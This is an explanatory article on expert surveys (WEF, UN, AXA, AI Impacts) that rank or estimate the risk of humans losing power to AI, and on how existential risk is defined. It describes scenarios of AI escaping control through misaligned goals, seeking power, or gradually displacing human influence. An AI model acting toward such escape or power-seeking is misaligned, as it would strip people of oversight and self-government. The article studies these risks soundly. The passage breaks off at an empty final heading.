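# Loss of human power to AI as an existential risk in expert surveys

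## What the surveys mean by existential risk and loss of human power

Loss of human power to AI is a possible future in which people can no longer direct the AI systems that shape their lives. Some researchers class it as an existential risk, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases, and much of the evidence is expert opinion. The World Economic Forum, the United Nations and the insurer AXA publish rankings in which panels of experts compare AI with other global threats. Other researchers have asked AI scientists and forecasters to estimate its probability.

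The surveys' rankings and numbers differ, sometimes by a lot. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement, and some arises because people answered different questions. One questionnaire mentions extinction while another mentions harm from AI in general, and a respondent can be alarmed about AI in general without being worried about extinction.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he classified risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. An existential risk is global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning that its bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition to refer to *premature* extinction and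 the potential for *desirable* development. He added "premature" because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only when the universe runs down, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. "Desirable" brings in a judgement about which futures are good, and critics have objected to it ever since. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves treats the two versions as essentially equivalent.

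Extinction is the clearest case. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. But humanity can also lose its potential while people are still alive. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic whose few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild a technological civilisation, which is collapse without recovery. Greaves also describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. People survive, possibly in great numbers, but have no power over what happens to them. Ord calls this sort of outcome an unrecoverable dystopia. If an AI system takes control instead of a regime, the outcome is disempowerment by AI.

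Many terrible things fall outside the definition. Bostrom classed moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as "endurable" because humanity could recover or find ways to cope. The only kind of warming he listed as a possible cause of extinction was runaway warming. Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar distinction for AI in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where a catastrophic risk affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk doesn't allow recovery. So an expert can rank climate change above AI for the next ten years without disagreeing with Bostrom.

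Permanence is the hardest part to judge. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because that future is still possible. That seems wrong, so Greaves prefers to ask how much *expected* value an event removes, weighting each possible future by its probability. Survey respondents face the same problem, usually with only a few seconds to resolve it.

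Specialists and journalists also treat existential risk and extinction risk as the same. The review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025) uses the two terms interchangeably for its own purposes. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the press keeps reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century as a one in six chance of extinction.

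### Losing control, handing over power, and power in few hands

"Loss of control" is less clearly defined than "existential risk" and has no standard definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for one in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries, and found no clear, common version in either. Two official definitions, both quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), differ widely. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". If engineers could not reliably shut down a single model for one afternoon, the event would meet the European definition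 but fall far short of the report's. A sensible person would give the two events very different probabilities.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the problem starts earlier, because writers never settle what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry, and people might similarly keep every AI system obedient and still lose the things they care about. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough, and AI far below superintelligence could cause that disruption. The definition is reasonable but too broad for interpreting surveys, where most respondents are thinking of AI itself taking control.

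Here, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems that matter to their future. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose the power to shape that future, perhaps permanently. Loss of control may lead to disempowerment, though Chin and colleagues object that writers often assume this without showing how it would happen.

People could lose power to AI in at least three ways, and survey questions often merge them. In one, an AI system escapes control. It pursues goals its makers did not want, which is called misalignment, and is too capable for them to stop.

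*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without any AI seeking power, through many small and individually sensible decisions to let machines do a job. As AI becomes the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship, the feedback that kept institutions responsive to people weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, needs its citizens' work less and has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this loss of influence.

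In the remaining scenario, which Bostrom considered, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and rules the world through it. He listed this separately from a superintelligence that takes over with faulty goals. Because the AI does what the group wants, better alignment could even strengthen the group's position.

The phrase "loss of human power to AI" covers both AI escaping human control and people gradually handing control to it, because in both cases people as a whole end up without power over the machines. It leaves out rule by a few people with obedient AI, which is also a grave danger but a different one, with mostly political remedies. Some classifications in the field group these risks differently. Grey and Segerie put the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI under one heading, "systemic risks", so an expert's answer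 about "systemic" AI risk could be about either. The safety policies of the AI companies xAI and Naver, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates, list loss of control and misuse as separate risks.

Answers to any question that contains the word "existential" can also depend on what respondents value. Greaves notes that if AI replaced humanity as the dominant kind of being on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had good lives. A respondent who agrees could consistently put 50% on people losing power to AI and 5% on existential catastrophe from AI.

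### Four ways of asking

Researchers mostly put these matters to experts in one of four ways. The sample questions are made up, to show the type.

- Severity ranking: "On a scale from 1 to 7, how severe would the effects be over the next ten years if people lost control of advanced AI?"
- Choice of top risks: "From this list of 25 risks, pick the five that worry you most."
- Probability estimate: "What is the chance, in per cent, that people will have permanently lost control of advanced AI by 2100?"
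- Delphi study, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds: "Your first answer was 10%. Half the panel answered 5% or less, for the reasons below. What is your answer now?"

A severity score covers Bostrom's scope and intensity but not probability. An expert who thinks loss of control would be ruinous should score it 7, whether they give it one chance in ten thousand or expect it next year. Some respondents probably let likelihood affect their scores, and we cannot tell from the scores how much.

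Asking respondents to pick their top risks is useful because it makes them compare risks, when they could otherwise call every risk severe. The result is the number of respondents who put each risk on their short list. If they may name only five risks and every respondent ranks loss of control sixth, it gets no votes.

Probability estimates are the easiest to compare between surveys, as long as the event and the date match. They describe the respondent's own uncertainty. Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding could not yet rule it out.

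The Delphi method is a procedure whose rounds can include different types of question, such as severity scores or probabilities. Participants can learn from one another's reasons, and anonymity is meant to reduce the pressure to conform. Their answers tend to converge, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether they were persuaded by good reasons or just moved towards the middle of the panel's answers.

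Researchers usually summarize the answers with a mean or a median. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance of some disaster at 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 50 and 75%. The mean is 17%, and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. The two highest answers cause nearly all of the gap. If both had been 10%, the mean would be about 5% and the median would not change. The median better describes a typical member of the group, and "the experts put it at 17%" describes the group poorly because none of them gave an answer near 17%. But the median also hides the fact that two of the nine think disaster is at least as likely as not. A reader who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should act on the mean.

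### Who answers

General risk panels draw heavily on leaders in business and government, who know how shocks affect companies, budgets and voters. Few of them have studied how an AI system could escape human control. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020) describes the World Economic Forum's ranking as showing how leading political and economic actors perceive risks, and distinguishes this from an examination of the risks themselves. It also argues that recording these perceptions is valuable because they drive collective action.

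AI researchers know how people build AI systems and how those systems fail, but the risk from AI also depends on how companies, armies and regulators behave, which a career in machine learning teaches little about. Cremer and Kemp doubt whether a survey of machine learning researchers, which Ord drew on for his estimate of AI risk, can establish that AI is an existential risk at all.

Specialists in AI risk have thought longest about the exact question and know the arguments on both sides. But many of them chose the field because they were already worried about the danger, so a high average estimate among them partly reflects who enters the field.

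Superforecasters, by contrast, are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests. They have shown that they can weigh evidence without attachment to a topic, but mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. It is unknown how well this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

None of the four groups has had feedback on this kind of judgement. Bostrom observed that people learned to handle fires and epidemics by trial and error, which is impossible with existential disasters. He also warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to find a scenario plausible because films and novels have made it familiar. Experts may share this bias, which could make a war against robots seem more plausible to them than a slow handover of administrative work.

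### An objection to the concept

Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definitions of existential risk assume a particular idea of the good life. They call this the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: that humans should develop into something more than human, that the best world contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now (strong longtermism). Their best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, which Bostrom's definition counts as an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Few people would agree, and Cremer and Kemp note that even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes this one about well-being. In *Ripples on the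 Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) also trace the early field to a techno-utopian world view, and describe more recent work that focuses less on ethics and more on how global systems fail.

Ord's wording looks more neutral, and he proposes that humanity first reach safety and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can know which risks threaten that potential before deciding what it is. They also find the definitions too vague for measurement, because it is unclear how much potential humanity must lose and how certain the permanence of the loss must be. They recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

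Those who count permanent loss of control over AI as an existential risk can start from Cremer and Kemp's suggestion to identify the dystopias that most value systems would reject. Permanent loss of control is a strong candidate because people need to be able to act on their values, whether they care about equality, faith or being left alone, and an irreversible loss of control takes that ability away. Cremer and Kemp's democratic complaint also supports this view. If it is wrong for a small elite to settle humanity's future, it is hardly better for no human to have a say in it.

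Greaves doubts that purely descriptive definitions would help much with disagreement about values, because people would then agree on which events count but disagree about how bad they are. On the charge of longtermism, Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not depend on longtermism, and they base their own case on standard cost-benefit analysis. They were writing about government policy and were not answering Cremer and Kemp.

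Despite these replies, vagueness remains a serious problem for survey questions about "existential catastrophe" that leave each respondent to decide what the words mean. It matters little when a question describes an event and gives a date, such as people being unable to shut down advanced AI by 2100.

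## Rankings of global risks by general panels of experts

In 2026 three large panels compared AI with threats such as war, climate change and recession. AI came fifth out of 33 risks over ten years in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* and 12th out of 28 in the second *Global Risk Report* from the United Nations. It came first out of 20 among the experts in Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, a survey for the French insurer AXA. Respondents in all three saw AI as one broad item on a list of other broad items, not as a defined event with a date, and each organiser used its own method to turn the answers into a ranking.

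### The World Economic Forum's severity scores

The World Economic Forum collected survey responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 and kept 1,302, after removing duplicates and responses from people who took less than two minutes or answered only the questions about themselves. About 38% of respondents worked in business and 24% in universities, and most of the others came from civil society, international organisations and governments. Europe and Northern America supplied 56% of the sample, and sub-Saharan Africa less than 6%. Only 1,105 people scored the severity of at least one risk, so the severity rankings are based on fewer people than the reported "over 1,300" suggests.

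The Forum counts something as a global risk if it would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", a much lower threshold than Bostrom's. A long recession would meet it, and the Forum's list of 33 risks includes both economic downturn and inflation.

For the main rankings, the Forum asked respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity) of the following risks" over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). It then ranked the risks by average score. The word "likely" may have led some respondents to take probability into account and give low scores to disasters they thought improbable.

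In a separate question, the Forum asked people to name the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". The table shows how AI and every risk in the Forum's environmental category ranked by number of votes.

| Item | Votes for 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
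| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 21st | 26th | 2nd |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Natural resource shortages | 14th | 17th | 6th |
| Pollution | 24th | 9th | 10th |
| Non-weather-related natural disasters | 27th | 32nd | 33rd |

Over ten years, the only other risk ahead of AI was misinformation and disinformation, in fourth place.

AI climbed further between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other item. According to the World Economic Forum, AI may rank low over two years because respondents see its harms as "still relatively distant" or because they counted them under more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The survey did not test either explanation. If the second is right, AI's two-year rank understates how much respondents worry about it.

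AI came eighth in the votes for 2026 but 30th for severity over a two-year period that includes 2026, probably because a small minority can affect a ranking by votes more than a ranking by average severity ratings. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, named AI as the most likely crisis of the year, but this was enough for eighth place because the votes were spread over 33 risks. Those 50 people may be very worried, but they have little effect on an average that includes about a thousand others.

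In the Forum's other large survey, conducted between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies picked the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and in the top five in 20. AI could therefore be near the bottom of one Forum list and at the top of another over the same two-year period. The surveys differed in their respondents, in whether they covered the world or one country, and in whether people scored every risk or picked a few.

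In its press release of 14 January 2026, the World Economic Forum wrote that "AI anxiety soars while environmental risks declined in ranking in the short term", which could suggest that AI had risen sharply up the list in a year while the environment had fallen. AI did enter the top ten in the vote for 2026, but it rose only one place in the ten-year ranking, from sixth to fifth. Its jump of 25 places is the difference between its positions in the two-year and ten-year rankings from the same questionnaire. Most environmental items did lose ground in the two-year ranking, which extreme weather had led in the 2022 report, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). Environmental risks still took the top three places in the ten-year ranking.

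### What the Forum's AI item covers

The World Economic Forum defines its AI item as the harm that progress in AI and related technology, including generative AI, does to people, companies, ecosystems or economies, whether or not anyone intended it. This covers both human extinction and a company losing customers because of a faulty chatbot. The definition contains nothing about control, power or permanence. The definition of "Critical change to Earth systems" is much closer to the idea of an existential risk, because it refers to long-term, self-perpetuating and potentially irreversible changes.

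The AI item is broad, but other items overlap with it. The unemployment item, ranked 14th over ten years, includes people who lose work to automation, so someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs could give a high score to the AI item, the unemployment item or both. The misinformation item includes fabricated content, and there are separate items for cyber insecurity and for censorship and surveillance. "Concentration of strategic resources and technologies", ranked 11th over ten years, covers a small number of people, businesses or states controlling access to important technologies. It is the closest item on the list to rule by a few people with obedient AI.

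The World Economic Forum's report discusses loss of control in "AI at large", a section on the long-term dangers of AI. The section opens with three main points. Productivity and unemployment could rise together and leave economies permanently divided. People could lose their sense of purpose and their agreement on basic facts. Military uses of AI could make conflicts escalate quickly, perhaps by accident. The part on purpose includes two paragraphs on loss of control, which the report calls "the ultimate threat to societies".

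The Forum describes a slow process in which power could shift from humans to AI over the next decade as AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over more of what people do. Small improvements could be enough for this to happen, even if AI capabilities do not grow exponentially. This is closer to the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues described than to an AI system escaping its makers. The Forum adds that companies might stop understanding their own systems if they use AI to develop more AI, and that progress might then be too fast for regulators to keep up. Its recommendations are mostly about retraining, social protection and public awareness, but it also calls for common minimum standards, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems.

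This section is weak evidence of what the survey respondents feared. The Forum's staff wrote it, drawing on the survey and on interviews and workshops with 161 people, and the respondents had not read it when they scored the risks in the summer of 2025.

In the survey, the Forum gave respondents ten risks at random and asked them to pick up to five others that each was likely to trigger. Misinformation and cyber insecurity, both familiar problems that were already happening, were among the risks that respondents connected most closely with AI. They could not have chosen loss of control because it was not on the list.

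Another question, which came closer to asking about catastrophe, had respondents rate the outlook for each category of risk on a five-step scale from "calm", meaning a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", meaning that such catastrophes are looming. For the environment over ten years, nearly three-quarters chose one of the two worst steps. Respondents were most hopeful about technology, though only 18% expected a calm or stable outlook. Technology is a wider category than AI, but a panel that expected to lose control of AI within ten years would probably not be most hopeful about technology.

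The Forum also uses the word "existential" in its commentary, but not in Bostrom's sense. It attributes the lead of environmental items in the ten-year ranking to the "existential nature of environmental risks". Respondents were not asked whether any of the risks would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the rest of the ranking suggests that they were not judging risks by that standard. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards came 20th and infectious diseases 22nd, both behind online harms such as cyberbullying, which came 18th. The item that includes volcanoes and asteroid strikes came last.

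### The United Nations' measure of importance

Respondents to the UN's survey rated how likely each of 28 risks was and how severe it would be, and the organisers combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also judged how soon each risk would materialise and how ready international institutions were to deal with it. The Executive Office of the Secretary-General ran the survey, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) gives the dates as 19 February to 24 April 2026. About 1,300 people from 155 countries took part, from governments, international organisations, business, civil society and universities.

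Importance scores that combine likelihood with severity favour harms that are already under way. In the first edition, the United Nations (2024) ranked misinformation third for importance, and 84% of respondents thought it was already happening. An expert who considers loss of control ruinous but improbable would give it a middling importance score, similar to that of a serious but survivable problem that was almost certain to occur.

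Climate change inaction ranked first in both 2024 and 2026. According to *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, AI and frontier technologies rose five places to 12th and large-scale war rose six places to fourth. Biorisks and pandemics each fell eight places, to 19th and 20th respectively. The United Nations says concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the risk of power concentration, has risen sharply.

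In 2024, a small change in score could move a risk several places. Scores ranged from 37.2 for climate change inaction to 23.4 for an event in space, with many risks bunched in the middle. AI ranked 17th with 31.0, only 1.1 points behind pandemics in 12th. Pandemics and biorisks both ranked above AI in 2024 and below it in 2026, and no other risks lost as much perceived importance between the surveys, so AI gained some of its five places because respondents were less worried about disease. The panel also changed, from about 1,100 people in 136 countries to 1,300 in 155, which could account for some of the movement. Concern about AI probably rose, given that the UN singles it out, but the ranks alone do not establish by how much.

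In 2024 all five environmental items were in the top eight:

- climate change inaction, 1st
- large-scale pollution, 2nd
- natural hazards, 4th
- biodiversity decline, 6th
- natural resource shortages, 8th

By 2026 the environmental category as a whole had lost a little importance, though climate inaction had kept its lead. EcoAvant's *Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026) explains that pollution and biodiversity decline dropped out of the group of risks that respondents considered both important and badly covered by institutions. Preparation for these two risks had not improved, but respondents thought they mattered less than before. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that in the ranking by how soon respondents expected each risk, biodiversity decline fell 17 places, pollution ten and resource shortages eight. Natural hazards stayed in the important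 but badly covered group, and respondents in every region still rated resource shortages as important.

The UN's leading item, climate change inaction, means that governments, companies or citizens do too little to slow global warming and adapt to it, whereas the Forum's leading item, extreme weather, is a physical event. The Forum has no item for climate inaction. According to Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk* (2026), climate action failure has been absent from the Forum's global risks since 2024. Neither organisation has an item for a failure to act on AI.

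The UN's list is more useful on power because it has an item for technology-driven power concentration, separate from its AI item. Respondents could therefore distinguish between a few people gaining power through technology and other harms from AI. Power concentration ranked 19th for importance in 2024, with a score of 30.8, almost the same as AI's 31.0. In 2026 it ranked 22nd for preparedness and AI ranked 24th, as Xinhua reports. The low preparedness rankings mean that respondents thought international institutions were badly prepared for these risks, not that they were unconcerned about them.

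Coverage of war was similarly confused. The text of allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) contradicts its headline by describing climate inaction as the most important risk overall. War had risen 16 places for imminence, to fifth, and was in the top six on all four of the survey's measures.

Concern about AI also varied by region. In 2024, AI and frontier technologies were among the ten most important risks in two of the seven regions (Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia). By 2026 they had entered the top ten in Europe and North America. In Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, allAfrica reports, people had become more worried about AI and the growing power of technology companies. Latin American and Caribbean respondents were mainly concerned about inequality, disinformation and climate change. Weapons of mass destruction entered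 the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania.

The regional pattern may arise because people worry more about AI where they use it more. According to the World Economic Forum, 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. People who use AI at work might worry about their jobs or about how the technology will develop, and the UN's question does not separate these worries.

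The 2024 survey asked when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. For AI and frontier technologies, 42% of respondents chose the years from 2025 to 2031, a larger share than for any other risk in that period. The question's wording also leaves room for many kinds of harm, such as mass unemployment or large numbers of convincing fakes during elections.

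### AXA's ranking of emerging risks

Experts put AI above climate change in only one of the three rankings, AXA's. The insurer published its 13th annual report with the polling company Ipsos on 13 October 2026. The survey ran from 14 May to 24 June, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). It asked 4,345 risk experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to order 20 risks by potential impact.

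Among the experts, AI and big data came first, up from fourth in 2025. Climate change came second. It had led every earlier expert list except the one from 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Ipsos, the rest of the top ten were geopolitical instability, cyber risks, energy risks, social tensions and movements, social fragmentation, financial stability, macroeconomic risks, and, in tenth place, natural resources and biodiversity, the only other environmental risk on the list. Members of the public in every age group still put climate change first. AI rose from seventh to second in the public's ranking.

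Respondents chose their main risks, and only those who included AI answered further questions about it. The finding that 54% of experts see AI as a rapidly emerging risk therefore applies only to experts who chose AI, and the others could well have answered differently.

When people can choose only a few risks, one risk can rise in the ranking because others lose votes. Suppose 100 experts each pick their five main risks, and 60 include climate change while 55 include AI. A war then drives up energy prices, and ten of the 60 replace climate change with energy. AI now leads by 55 to 50, although nobody has become more worried about it. AXA warned that events during its fieldwork, including tensions in the Middle East that pushed up energy prices, may have influenced its results. In the real survey, concern about AI very likely did grow, since AI rose three places among the experts and five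 among the public in a single year.

Broad items also rank higher under this method. Suppose 40 of 100 experts choose climate change, while 45 choose AI: 15 because of privacy, 15 because of jobs, 10 because nobody can explain its decisions and 5 because people might lose control of it. AI ranks above climate change if it is listed as a single item, but if the four concerns are listed separately, none gets more than 15 votes.

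AXA's list covers "emerging risks", a term insurers use for dangers that are new or changing so quickly that past claims are a poor guide to future losses. The term describes how new and uncertain a danger is, not whether humanity could recover from it. A new kind of online fraud is an emerging risk but will not end civilisation. An asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction would be an existential risk but not an emerging one, because the danger is as old as the Earth. An expert could therefore put AI at the top of AXA's list and consistently believe that the chance of permanent loss of control is zero.

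### Whether a high place for AI means fear of losing control

A headline such as Infobae's, which tells readers that risk experts now fear AI more than climate change, invites the conclusion that the experts are afraid of AI taking over. But each organiser's AI item combines many harms:

- The Forum's item covers all negative consequences of AI. "AI at large" gives an idea of the range: unemployment, inequality, loss of purpose and skills, loneliness, deepfakes, pollution and water use by data centres, military errors, weapons designed with AI, and loss of control.
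- The UN's item covers negative outcomes of AI and of other frontier technologies together. It has separate items for misinformation, cybersecurity, biorisks and technology-driven concentration of power.
- AXA's item covers AI and big data, so that a scandal over the misuse of personal records could count even if no advanced AI was involved.

AXA's survey provides the most direct evidence about which of these harms people had in mind. Infobae reports that the most common reason for concern about AI was human rights, bias and the misuse of data, which 34% of both experts and the public gave. Jobs came next, with 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the "black box" effect, which means that nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. Loss of human control over advanced AI was not among the top three reasons. Among those who chose AI as a main risk, 65% of the experts and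 67% of the public also felt vulnerable to it in their daily lives. They were probably thinking of things that already happen, such as a computer program turning down their loan application.

The black box effect is somewhat related to control, because a system whose reasons are hidden is hard to correct. Matthieu Caillat, who heads technology and AI at an AXA subsidiary, also attributed AI's rise to the speed of its development and described deep uncertainty as systems gain autonomy. Some of AXA's experts may well have been thinking of AI that escapes human direction, but the published reasons suggest they were a minority.

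The evidence from the Forum's panel is less direct. Respondents thought AI's harms would be far more severe over ten years than over two, even though deepfakes and job losses were already in the news in 2025. They must expect either a new kind of harm or much more of the existing kinds. Loss of control would explain the rise, but so would mass unemployment. Misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the risks they linked most closely to AI, which favours the more ordinary explanations, but they could choose loss of control only by writing it in as a missing risk.

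A low ranking also doesn't show that few experts fear losing control to AI. Suppose that 10 of 100 respondents are certain that AI will permanently take power from people within ten years and rate its severity 7, while the other 90 think mainly of lost jobs and rate it 4. The average is 4.3, so AI would rank well below extreme weather if all 100 rated that 5. The scale stops at 7, so a respondent who expects the end of human self-government cannot give AI a higher score than another respondent gives very bad floods. An average severity score can therefore hide the group whose views matter most for judging an existential risk.

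The Forum could remove much of this uncertainty by adding a separate item for loss of control. It already divides environmental harm into six items, so its results can show that respondents worry far more about extreme weather than about earthquakes. A high rank for a single item called "adverse outcomes of environmental change" would leave the same uncertainty about which harm respondents had in mind.

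## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered much more direct questions about loss of human power than the general risk panels have. Since 2022, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked them how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its latest round, from December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean about 18%.

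A few months earlier, researchers at University College London (UCL) had asked a similar population an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the same person could sincerely have contributed to both.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading AI research venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reported the first round. The first two rounds covered only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The third covered six venues and went to about 20,000 people, each of whom was offered $50 to take part (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

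For the fourth round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results, the latest in the series, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It had collected the answers 21 months earlier, so they reflect researchers' views in late 2024.

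| Round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mean | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | not asked | not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates refer to when this will be feasible, not to when companies will replace their staff. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, mostly between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

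AI Impacts has kept an older question from the 2016 questionnaire. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so either the researchers with the highest estimates had become less pessimistic or fewer of them had answered.

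Most respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome like human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### Three wordings of one question

In 2023 AI Impacts used three versions of its question about extinction and disempowerment, and each respondent saw one of them, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the date:

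- The general wording asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome.
- The control wording asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The 100-year wording repeated the general one and added "within the next 100 years".

| Wording | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
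| Control | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| 100-year | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

In both years, the control wording had a higher median and mean than the general wording. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, but the general wording covers other routes too, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the control wording should have produced lower answers. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce the 2023 gap between the means less than 1% of the time.

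Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers cannot all be right. One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. "Inability to control" describes a specific scenario, while "future AI advances" is vague. Some respondents may also have misread the control wording as asking how likely advanced AI is to destroy us if we cannot control it, a probability that could reasonably be much higher.

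The control wording is the closest any large survey of AI researchers has come to asking about loss of power to AI. Its median answer was 10%, but the wording itself probably added a few points. The press account of the 2024 round gives separate figures only for the general wording, where the median was also 10%. Across all three wordings, the mean from 1,489 people was 18.2%, with 51% of them giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

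Researchers became somewhat more pessimistic between 2023 and 2024, but almost certainly not twice as worried, even though the median on the general wording rose from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a small group changes its mind. The mean for the general wording rose by only 2.1 percentage points, and the mean across all three wordings rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, with the 2023 results weighted by number of answers.

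The mean answer to the question with a 100-year limit was only slightly below the mean for the general question, which has no time limit. Taken literally, the answers imply that respondents expect nearly all of the danger to fall within a century. They may well believe that, since most expect machines to outperform people at every task long before then. But they could also have answered both questions from the same vague unease.

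All three wordings combine two outcomes, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between them. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. It wanted to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people survive, and it suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the answers, because some respondents described other disasters in their comments. News headlines nevertheless reported the 2023 median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

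The wording could also lead respondents to leave out some kinds of disempowerment. A researcher who is sure that people will lose power but live comfortably would answer 0% if they did not think this outcome "similarly" severe to extinction.

Respondents were more confident that AI would be surprising and hard to understand than that it would seek power, although a sizeable minority expected it to do so. In 2023, about 650 of them judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. More than 80% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 could know an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

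### Leading questions

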